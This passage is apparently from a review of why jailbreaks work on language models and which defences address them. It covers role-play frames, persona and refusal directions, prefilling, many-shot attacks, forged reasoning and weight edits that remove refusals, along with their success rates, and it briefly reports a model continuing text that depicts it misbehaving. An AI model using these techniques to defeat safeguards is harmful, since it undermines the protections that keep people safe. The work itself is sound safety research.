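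Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that instructions placed after the request can't affect the model's states at the request, which makes the high scores there less surprising. But the persona and part of the scenario come before the request and could have changed those states, so the high scores were not guaranteed.

The low scores at the assistant-start position are also partly expected, because a model that is about to answer both the harmful request and its harmless partner should have similar states just before answering. But the score was far below 1 even when the model went on to refuse. The frames therefore seem to weaken the contrast between harmful and harmless requests in general, and the model failed to refuse where they weakened it most.

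A shrinking contrast also doesn't show which of the two averages moved. The harmful request may look less harmful, or the frame may make the harmless request look harmful. The second is realistic because some frames themselves ask for attack tactics. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, an automated judge found harmful content in 31% of the answers to harmless requests.

For the Llama and Qwen models, some of the change could also come from removing the system message. The plain prompts included one telling the model to be a helpful assistant, and the framed prompts did not. Gemma's chat template doesn't accept system messages, so its prompts had none in either condition. The system message therefore can't be the cause of the change in Gemma, which scored 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the assistant-start position.

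Some groups were also very small. In the threat-analyst frame, Llama-3.1-8B stopped refusing 453 of the AdvBench requests it had originally refused and kept refusing only 4. The difference between lost and kept refusals remained when the researchers excluded frames with fewer than 20 kept refusals.

### Which part of the frame matters?

To find out, Chowdhury and colleagues divided each frame into three parts and tested all eight combinations. The persona part gave the model a role and an assignment. The scenario part introduced the request as an event in a story or exercise. The instructions came after the request and told the model what to produce and what rules to follow. This experiment kept the system message the same throughout. Averaged over Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the results were:

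| Parts present | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the instructions raised the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding the persona to both raised it by another 12.4 points.

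The scenario and the instructions strengthen each other. Adding their separate effects predicts harmful answers to about 32% of requests in the table, and multiplying the odds predicts about 35%. The actual figure was 65.8%, so the interaction appears on either scale. This calculation is rough because it uses averages over several models and frames.

These results help assess the three accounts of role-play in the previous section. Instructions had the largest effect of any single part, which fits Wei and colleagues' view that DAN works through its instructions. But the persona and scenario together reached 50.5% without them, so detailed instructions after the request aren't necessary. The persona had little effect alone but a much larger one in combination. These personas were all professionals, however, so a character like DAN might have a different effect.

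The persona's contribution is also the least certain. The judge marked about 16% of all answers as uncertain. Even if all those labels were wrong in the least favourable way, adding the scenario to the instructions, or the instructions to the scenario, would still increase harmful answers. The persona could increase or decrease them, depending on which labels were wrong.

The table can't distinguish competing objectives from mismatched generalization, because each added part both increases the pressure to answer and makes the prompt less like ordinary safety training data.

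### Changing the internal states directly

Chowdhury and colleagues then edited the states at the assistant-start position without changing the prompts. With the best settings, adding the missing part of the harmful–harmless contrast back to the states for framed prompts restored refusal for up to 100% of the requests where it had been lost. Removing the contrast from plain requests eliminated refusal for up to 96.8% of them. They found and tested the directions on the same requests, so these figures are best cases.

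The researchers later tested the edits on requests they had not used to set them. Each edit moved the assistant-start states toward their average when one part of the frame was missing. With no persona present, the scenario edit reduced harmful answers by 13 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model, and the instructions edit reduced them by 11 to 35. The effects were less consistent when the persona was present. Most of these requests had already appeared in the team's earlier analyses, so this was not a completely fresh test.

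The edits also made the models refuse harmless requests. The scenario edit raised these refusals by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, which ended up refusing nearly everything. The edit therefore didn't simply restore the models' ability to act on the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

A narrower edit on Llama was more selective. Replacing the output of three attention heads with their output when the scenario was absent reduced harmful answers by 56.2 percentage points and raised refusals of harmless requests by only 0.4. But the judge had found only 14% of the answers to harmless requests useful even before the edit, so the small rise in refusals is less reassuring than it seems. Still, attention heads carry information between tokens, so the result suggests that the scenario changes what the model takes from the prompt as it starts to answer. Further tests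 failed to identify the path from these heads to the answer.

These experiments show that the assistant-start states affect refusal. They don't show why role-play weakens refusal in those states, because strengthening it should help whether other objectives suppressed it or safety training never linked it to role-play.

### A separate direction for the persona

Amplifying the refusal direction was not enough to stop role-play jailbreaks in Bosco and Srinivasan's *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), which suggests that role-play does more than weaken refusal. Their main model was Falcon-Mamba-7B, which carries information between tokens in a running memory instead of through attention. When a detector flagged a prompt as harmful, they amplified the refusal direction throughout the answer. This reduced the success rate of prefix injection from 98.0% to 5.0%, but that of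 role-play only from 81.5% to 30.0%.

They therefore looked for a second direction, the one that a role-play prompt adds to the model's internal states on a harmful request. They called this the persona direction and tested the two edits separately and together. They also tried a stronger persona attack on Mistral-7B, which does use attention:

| Edit | Role-play on Falcon-Mamba | Stronger persona attack on Mistral |
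|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Amplify refusal | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Suppress the persona | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

The Falcon-Mamba figures come from a simpler version of the edit than the one that reached 30.0%. On Mistral, multiplying the odds for the separate edits predicts that the attack would still succeed about 71% of the time with both applied, but it succeeded only 5.0% of the time. Role-play apparently has an effect that a stronger tendency to refuse doesn't undo, and removing that effect alone isn't enough to restore refusal.

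The persona and refusal directions may not correspond to A, the pull toward answering, and R in the A − R model. Bosco and Srinivasan got the persona direction from a whole role-play prompt, so it may include the effects of instructions and framing as well as character. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, the persona text alone had little effect. The two-part edit also doesn't generalize well. Against ordinary role-play on Mistral, it lowered the success rate only from 86.0% to 51.0%, and Bosco and Srinivasan describe it as specific to the attack.

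Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, pushed models directly toward a "compliant" persona without a role-play prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal of harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42.2% of the outputs were harmful answers, and 56.2% were incoherent or otherwise degraded. When they then removed the persona direction, refusal returned to 96.8%, which they take as evidence that the persona controls whether the model expresses a refusal it has already computed.

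That last result is weaker than it sounds. The 96.8% refusal rate came from removing the persona direction at layer 20 immediately after adding it there, so the removal mostly cancelled the addition. Removing the direction two layers later restored refusal to 85.9%, and four layers later to 49.8%. Removing it at layer 18, before it was added, had no effect. The experiment shows that a push toward compliance can override refusal. But the persona direction came from instructions to comply, such as requests for facts without warnings, so it may have more to do with following instructions than with playing a character.

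The two studies don't seem to have measured the same thing. In Zhong and Li's models, the persona direction pointed slightly away from refusal, with a cosine similarity between −0.28 and −0.18 (1 means two directions match, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposite). Bosco and Srinivasan found similarities between 0.52 and 0.76 in the comparable states of Llama and Mistral, so their persona direction pointed largely the same way as refusal. It was nearly unrelated to refusal at the output of the attention layers, which was the only place they could suppress the persona without also weakening refusal.

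### Do different jailbreaks share a mechanism?

If all jailbreaks changed a model's internal states in the same way, one explanation might cover them all. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found some support for this in four older open models. For each type of jailbreak, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery took the model's states at the last token of the instruction, with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the difference. They then subtracted this "jailbreak vector" from the model's states while it processed other jailbreaks that had worked.

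The vectors transferred well. After the subtraction, the average jailbreak success rate fell from 100% to below 14% for every vector on every model, and to below 1% on Qwen1.5-14B. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left the rate between 57% and 71%. The effect held across the two categories that Wei and colleagues had proposed, including for vectors from prefix injection and role-play. Adding a jailbreak vector to a plain harmful request produced harmful answers 27% to 93% of the time.

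However, every successful jailbreak makes the model answer when it would otherwise refuse, and a jailbreak vector may mostly capture that shared outcome. Subtracting the vector would then stop other jailbreaks even if they work in different ways.

Ball and colleagues also tested whether the attacks worked by making requests look harmless. Most did weaken the sign of harm measured at the end of the instruction. But the attacks that weakened it most were not the most successful, and a role-play attack that weakened it relatively little on Qwen1.5-14B succeeded 97% of the time. The researchers suggest the model may recognise the harm but either fail to trigger a refusal or follow the prompt's instructions instead. These possibilities correspond to the two usual explanations, so the measurement didn't distinguish between them.

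Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found clearer differences between attacks by measuring harm and refusal separately in Llama-3.1-8B. They compared DAN with PAIR, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, and CodeAttack, which hides it in computer code. In successful attacks, before the answer began, the signs were:

| Attack | Sign of harm | Sign of refusal |
|---|---|---|
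| DAN | Strong | Weak |
| PAIR | Weak | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Weak | Weak |

We would expect the CodeAttack result if safety training had not reached requests written as code. Under DAN, the model still registered the harm but refusal was weaker, much like with Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play frames. PAIR is harder to explain, because the model complied despite a strong sign of refusal. That doesn't fit the paper's summary, which says that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction.

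These findings are compatible with Ball and colleagues' if jailbreaks start differently but end similarly. Bosco and Srinivasan's results suggest the same, since amplifying refusal nearly stopped prefix injection but was much less effective against the role-play attack.

Measurements at the end of the prompt can't show whether the model still registers the harm in many-shot attacks. Chen and colleagues measured the drift toward harmless prompts only at the final token, where the model's internal state can mix what it has recognised with what it is about to do. Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, took a similar last-token measurement for automated attacks, including PAIR, rather than many-shot prompts. They found that successful attacks moved the state further toward harmless prompts than failed ones did. In both studies, the drift might mean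 that the model didn't recognise the harm, or only that refusal had weakened.

For many-shot attacks, a researcher could use Chowdhury and colleagues' method to compare the model's internal states for matched harmful and harmless requests placed after the same examples. Because the examples come before the request, they can change the model's internal states as it reads the request. If the difference between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong as more examples were added, the model would still be registering the harm. If the difference faded, the examples would be changing how the model reads the request.

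### Recognition during a prefilled answer

In a prefilling attack, the attacker adds text only after the assistant-start position, so the model's internal states at that position and at the request are exactly the same as when it refuses the plain request. Any sign of harm or refusal in those states is therefore still present at full strength.

So prefilling doesn't work by hiding the harm or by preventing the initial tendency to refuse. Whatever goes wrong happens during the answer.

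Chua and colleagues measured harm and refusal signals during answers, but did not test prefilling. Even when the prompt had weakened the harm signal, as with PAIR, it became strong again as the model wrote the harmful answer. With CodeAttack, it recovered only moderately. For DAN and PAIR, the refusal signal was also strong during the answer, but the model continued. The researchers think this signal came too late to change the answer's course. They plotted each type of attack at the token where its signals peaked, so the typical strength was probably lower.

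This agrees with *Any-Depth Alignment*, where harm became easier to detect as a harmful answer grew longer. A strong sign of refusal during a harmful answer is some of the most direct evidence that the tendency to continue can outweigh the tendency to refuse. It is also consistent with a gap in safety training, since ordinary safety data rarely include refusals in the middle of an answer.

Researchers could test this with recovery training by prefilling the same harmful openings before and after the training and measuring the signs of harm and refusal at every later token. If the sign of refusal was weak before training and strong afterwards, while the sign of harm stayed the same, the training would have supplied a missing link between registering harm and refusing. If the sign of refusal was already strong but the model acted on it only after training, the earlier failure would look more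 like the tendency to continue the text outweighing the tendency to refuse.

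## Does the diagnosis tell a developer which defence to choose?

Running that test would tell a developer why prefilling works, but some defences can stop an attack whatever its cause. A company can refuse to accept partly written answers, for example, or have a second model check every answer. Other defences make sense only if a particular explanation is right:

| Defence | What it assumes |
|---|---|
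| Train on refusals of the attacked kind of input | Safety training did not reach that input |
| Change the training objective, or train the model to rank some instructions above others | Another objective outweighs refusal |
| Train the model to reason about its rules before answering | The model can apply those rules to inputs its safety data left out |
| Stop accepting the input that the attack needs | The attacker has no other way to send it |
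| Filter requests and answers from outside the model | The filter can recognise harm in the text |

### Where the cause matters

The diagnosis matters most when a developer chooses training data. Lyu and colleagues nearly eliminated successful attacks with short prefills by training on refusals placed after harmful openings. Training on the same number of refusals of plain requests did not achieve this. A developer who thought the model was just too reluctant to refuse would have written the second, less effective kind of example.

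If the problem is a conflict between instructions, the developer can teach the model which ones take priority. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), training a model to put the developer's system prompt above the user's messages, and both above text from tools. But the ranking doesn't protect the model from an attack in the system prompt, which any API customer can write. The unethical-confidant prompt that failed on GPT-4 as a user message often worked as a system prompt. Even if the training succeeded, that wouldn't prove a conflict was the cause, because the model learns the ranking from examples of attacks, which also fill gaps in its safety training.

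### Closing the route

Anthropic has blocked prefilling jailbreaks on its newer models by ending support for prefilling. Claude Opus 4.6 launched without it on February 5, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, and later models don't support it either. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide for developers, gives a reason unrelated to jailbreaks. It says models now follow instructions well enough that most tasks that used prefilling no longer need it. One of those tasks is avoiding unnecessary refusals, for which the guide now recommends a clearly worded request.

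Whatever the motive, the change stops ordinary prefilling attacks through the API on these models. Older models still accept prefilled answers. They include Claude Haiku 4.5, which the guide lists as current.

The underlying weakness remains. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that Mythos 5 is "somewhat more vulnerable" to prefilling than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5 is also more likely to continue text that makes it appear to have already started misbehaving unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute also found this behaviour, which Anthropic considers neither fully novel nor actively dangerous. Fable 5, the generally available version, has the same weights, so it presumably has the same weakness, though its API doesn't let customers exploit it directly.

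An attacker can still put an invented partial answer in a user message and ask the model to continue it. Anthropic recommends this layout for resuming interrupted answers. But the model then begins a new assistant turn, which is where safety training has most of its effect. Any-Depth Alignment restored most refusals in Gemma-2 in a similar way, by making the model start a new turn partway through a harmful answer. Putting the partial answer in a user message also makes the attack more like prefix injection, because the model has to comply with a request to continue.

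Anthropic has closed another attack route related to shallow safety alignment. Since Claude Opus 4.7, customers have been unable to change the main sampling settings. Qi and colleagues had got harmful answers from Llama-2 by changing these settings. Anthropic listed the restriction in its release notes without giving a reason.

Many-shot attacks are harder to block this way. The basic version needs a way to insert invented dialogue, as Anil and colleagues noted, and Anthropic's API still allows this by accepting assistant messages earlier in a conversation. Customers have ordinary reasons to send them, such as supplying a chat's history. Even if an API rejected every assistant message the model had not written, an attacker could type the whole dialogue into one user message. A filter that looked only for the official speaker labels would miss dialogue that used different ones.

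### Putting a warning around the prompt

A company can also accept the long prompt but change it before the model reads it. Anil and colleagues tested two such changes against attacks that used 205 harmful examples, with requests about deception. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 61% of the time. Adding examples of refusals before the prompt lowered this only to 54%. Adding written warnings against being jailbroken before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. The difference between the two defences was similar for shorter attacks.

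Only the warnings came after the harmful examples, and this position may explain why they worked better, so the result doesn't show that models respond better to warnings than to examples. In Chen and colleagues' later tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a single refusal barely helped when placed at the start of a many-shot prompt but nearly stopped the attack when placed at the end. A fair comparison would put the warning and the refusals in the same places.

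The result also gives little evidence of why the attack works. The warning might help the model recognise an attack that its safety training hadn't covered, or it might strengthen refusal enough to outweigh the examples. A developer can use the warning without knowing which explanation is right, but would first need to check whether it makes the model refuse harmless long prompts. Anil and colleagues left that check to future work.

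### Filtering from outside

An outside filter can block a harmful answer even when an attack has overcome the model's own refusal. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as the model wrote them. They wrote rules describing allowed and forbidden content, then used language models to generate training examples from those rules.

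In an automated test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, the classifiers reduced the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Human testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier version, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on most of the forbidden questions. But that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so its result is only partial evidence about the version in the automated test, which refuses less and needs less compute. In a public challenge in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels of a later version, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

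Filters can have coverage gaps too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scattered harmful material through harmless-looking text or had the model answer in coded terms. A classifier that read only the answer could miss the meaning. The paper's new classifier reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. A classifier that needs less computing power screens all traffic first and passes on only suspicious exchanges. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic, and in 1,700 hours of testing nobody got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

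Even a refusal rate this low can mean that most blocked requests are harmless, because attacks are rare. As an invented example, suppose 100 out of a million requests are attacks, and a filter catches 95 of them but wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. It would block about 500 harmless requests, so roughly five out of six blocked requests would be mistakes.

When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request in a sensitive area, such as cybersecurity or biology, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a false alarm usually means a weaker answer rather than none. This mainly affects people with legitimate work in those areas. On cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8, and only selected partners get Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards removed. Anthropic describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible. SecurityWeek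 reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt soon after the launch, but Anthropic disputed that it was a real jailbreak.

The system card also compares Mythos 5 with and without extra safeguards, though against prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. In 129 browser tests, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time without the safeguards, 6.5% with the ones then in use and never with an updated set. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the improvement came entirely from the safeguards. But Anthropic developed the updated set in response to the 6.5% result, so the perfect score may overstate how well it would handle new attacks.

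### Having the model reason about its rules

Training a model to reason about safety aims to widen coverage without collecting examples of every attack. In OpenAI's December 2024 paper on its version, "Deliberative Alignment", Guan, Joglekar and colleagues gave a model OpenAI's safety policies and had it reason about them while answering. They trained on the best results with the policies removed from the prompt, so that the model learned to recall the policies itself. They then used reinforcement learning, with scores from a second model that could see the policies.

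The researchers also trained versions without any encoded or non-English safety examples, and these did about as well on such requests as a version trained on all the data. Reasoning could help here because a model that works out what an unfamiliar request, such as a coded message, is asking for can then apply the usual rule.

Prefilling tests on gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained with this method, show both the benefit and its limits. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports what happened when the researchers prefilled different parts of the model's output:

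| What the researchers fixed | Requests broken |
|---|---|
| The start of the reasoning | 25% |
| Empty reasoning and the start of the answer | At least 99% |
| Reasoning that imitated a safety check and approved the request | 92.2% |

In the first two rows, a request counts as broken if any of 115 attempts succeeded. The first and last rows are for the larger of the two gpt-oss models. When the model could still reason after the prefill, it usually explained why the request was forbidden and refused. That protection almost disappeared when the researchers left the reasoning empty or supplied a false conclusion for the model to continue.

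The difference between the first two rows may not be due to the reasoning alone. Emptying the reasoning removes a safety check, but it also creates an unfamiliar input, because a model trained to reason before every answer has probably had little safety training on answers that follow empty reasoning. The forged safety check is closer to competing objectives, since it looks much like the model's normal reasoning and makes an answer the natural next step.

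Attackers can interfere with a model's reasoning without prefilling it. In *H-CoT*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put imitation reasoning in the user's message and reduced the refusal rate of OpenAI's o1 from about 98% to below 2%. Shida and colleagues' compound role-play prompts (2026) contained no forged reasoning but still got harmful answers from the smaller gpt-oss model on five of seven topics. So training a model to reason about its rules can cover some inputs that its safety data left out, but not all of them, and it gives attackers the reasoning as another target.

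A company that hosts its own model can protect the reasoning better. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, customers can't turn off the model's reasoning. When a customer sends earlier reasoning back, the API checks whether the conversation before it has changed. These rules would make it harder to skip the reasoning or move it into a different conversation, though Anthropic doesn't present them as defences against jailbreaks.

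### What the defences cost

Most of these attacks exploit abilities that customers want. Anthropic tells developers that even one sentence giving Claude a role makes a difference, and calls examples "one of the most reliable ways to steer" the format and tone of its output. A defence that made the model ignore roles and examples would weaken DAN and many-shot attacks but also make the model less useful.

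With fiction, the harmless request and the attack can be nearly identical. In Franco's tests, reasons like a novelist's need for a violent scene helped get past Fable 5.1, but real novelists have the same need. If training makes a model react to the frame, the model may refuse harmless requests too, as Claude v1.3 did with a harmless question inside role-play prompts. But more refusal isn't inevitable. By Anthropic's own measurements, Mythos 5 refused harmless requests less often than any other recent Claude model, although it was somewhat more vulnerable to prefilling.

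A shorter context window would limit many-shot attacks, but it would also stop people from working with long documents. Training the model to ignore harmful examples is more selective. But if harmful and harmless examples act through the same internal mechanisms, as Anil and colleagues suspect, it may be hard to weaken the effect of the harmful ones without also weakening that of the harmless ones.

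Blocking prefilling gives developers less control over the format of answers. A developer who prefilled the opening bracket of a data format knew the answer would begin correctly. Anthropic's replacement, structured outputs, forces the answer to follow a given data format. For data, this is arguably better than prefilling, because it controls the whole answer instead of just the start. Structured outputs left beta testing a week before Opus 4.6 came out.

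Developers also used prefilling to remind the model of something during a very long conversation. They can now put the reminder in a user message, supply it through a tool or, on some newer models, send a system message partway through. Other uses have weaker replacements. For developers who used prefilling to skip an introductory sentence, Anthropic suggests telling the model not to write one and deleting any that still appear. Anthropic also once recommended prefilling to keep a fictional character consistent, which now depends on instructions that the model may not follow perfectly. Opus 5.5 also no longer lets developers force it to use a tool, such as a search function, so they have to explain in the prompt when to use it.

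### Models that anyone can download

No defence outside the model is reliable once people can download its weights. Someone running the model on their own computer controls the software around it, so they can remove filters and warnings, write any part of the assistant's turn, and skip the reasoning. A company can host an open-weight model behind a filter, but that filter doesn't affect anyone else's copy.

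Training is therefore the main defence that stays with the model, and users can undo that too. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* includes tests of models with weights edited to remove refusals. With five tries at each request and no prefilling, the edited Qwen3-Next Thinking gave harmful answers to 78.2% of requests, the edited Qwen3-Next Instruct to 91.6% and the edited gpt-oss-120B to 98.3%. Users could still remove refusals this way from a model that resisted prefilling perfectly.

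Resistance to prefilling could still make harmful use harder. GPT-5.2 compared harmful answers from the original gpt-oss-120B under prefilling with those from the edited copy, and rated the prefilled answers clearer and more complete in 86.9% of cases. For the two Qwen models, it usually rated the edited copies' answers higher. So at least for gpt-oss, an attacker who could no longer prefill would probably have to accept worse answers or find another attack.
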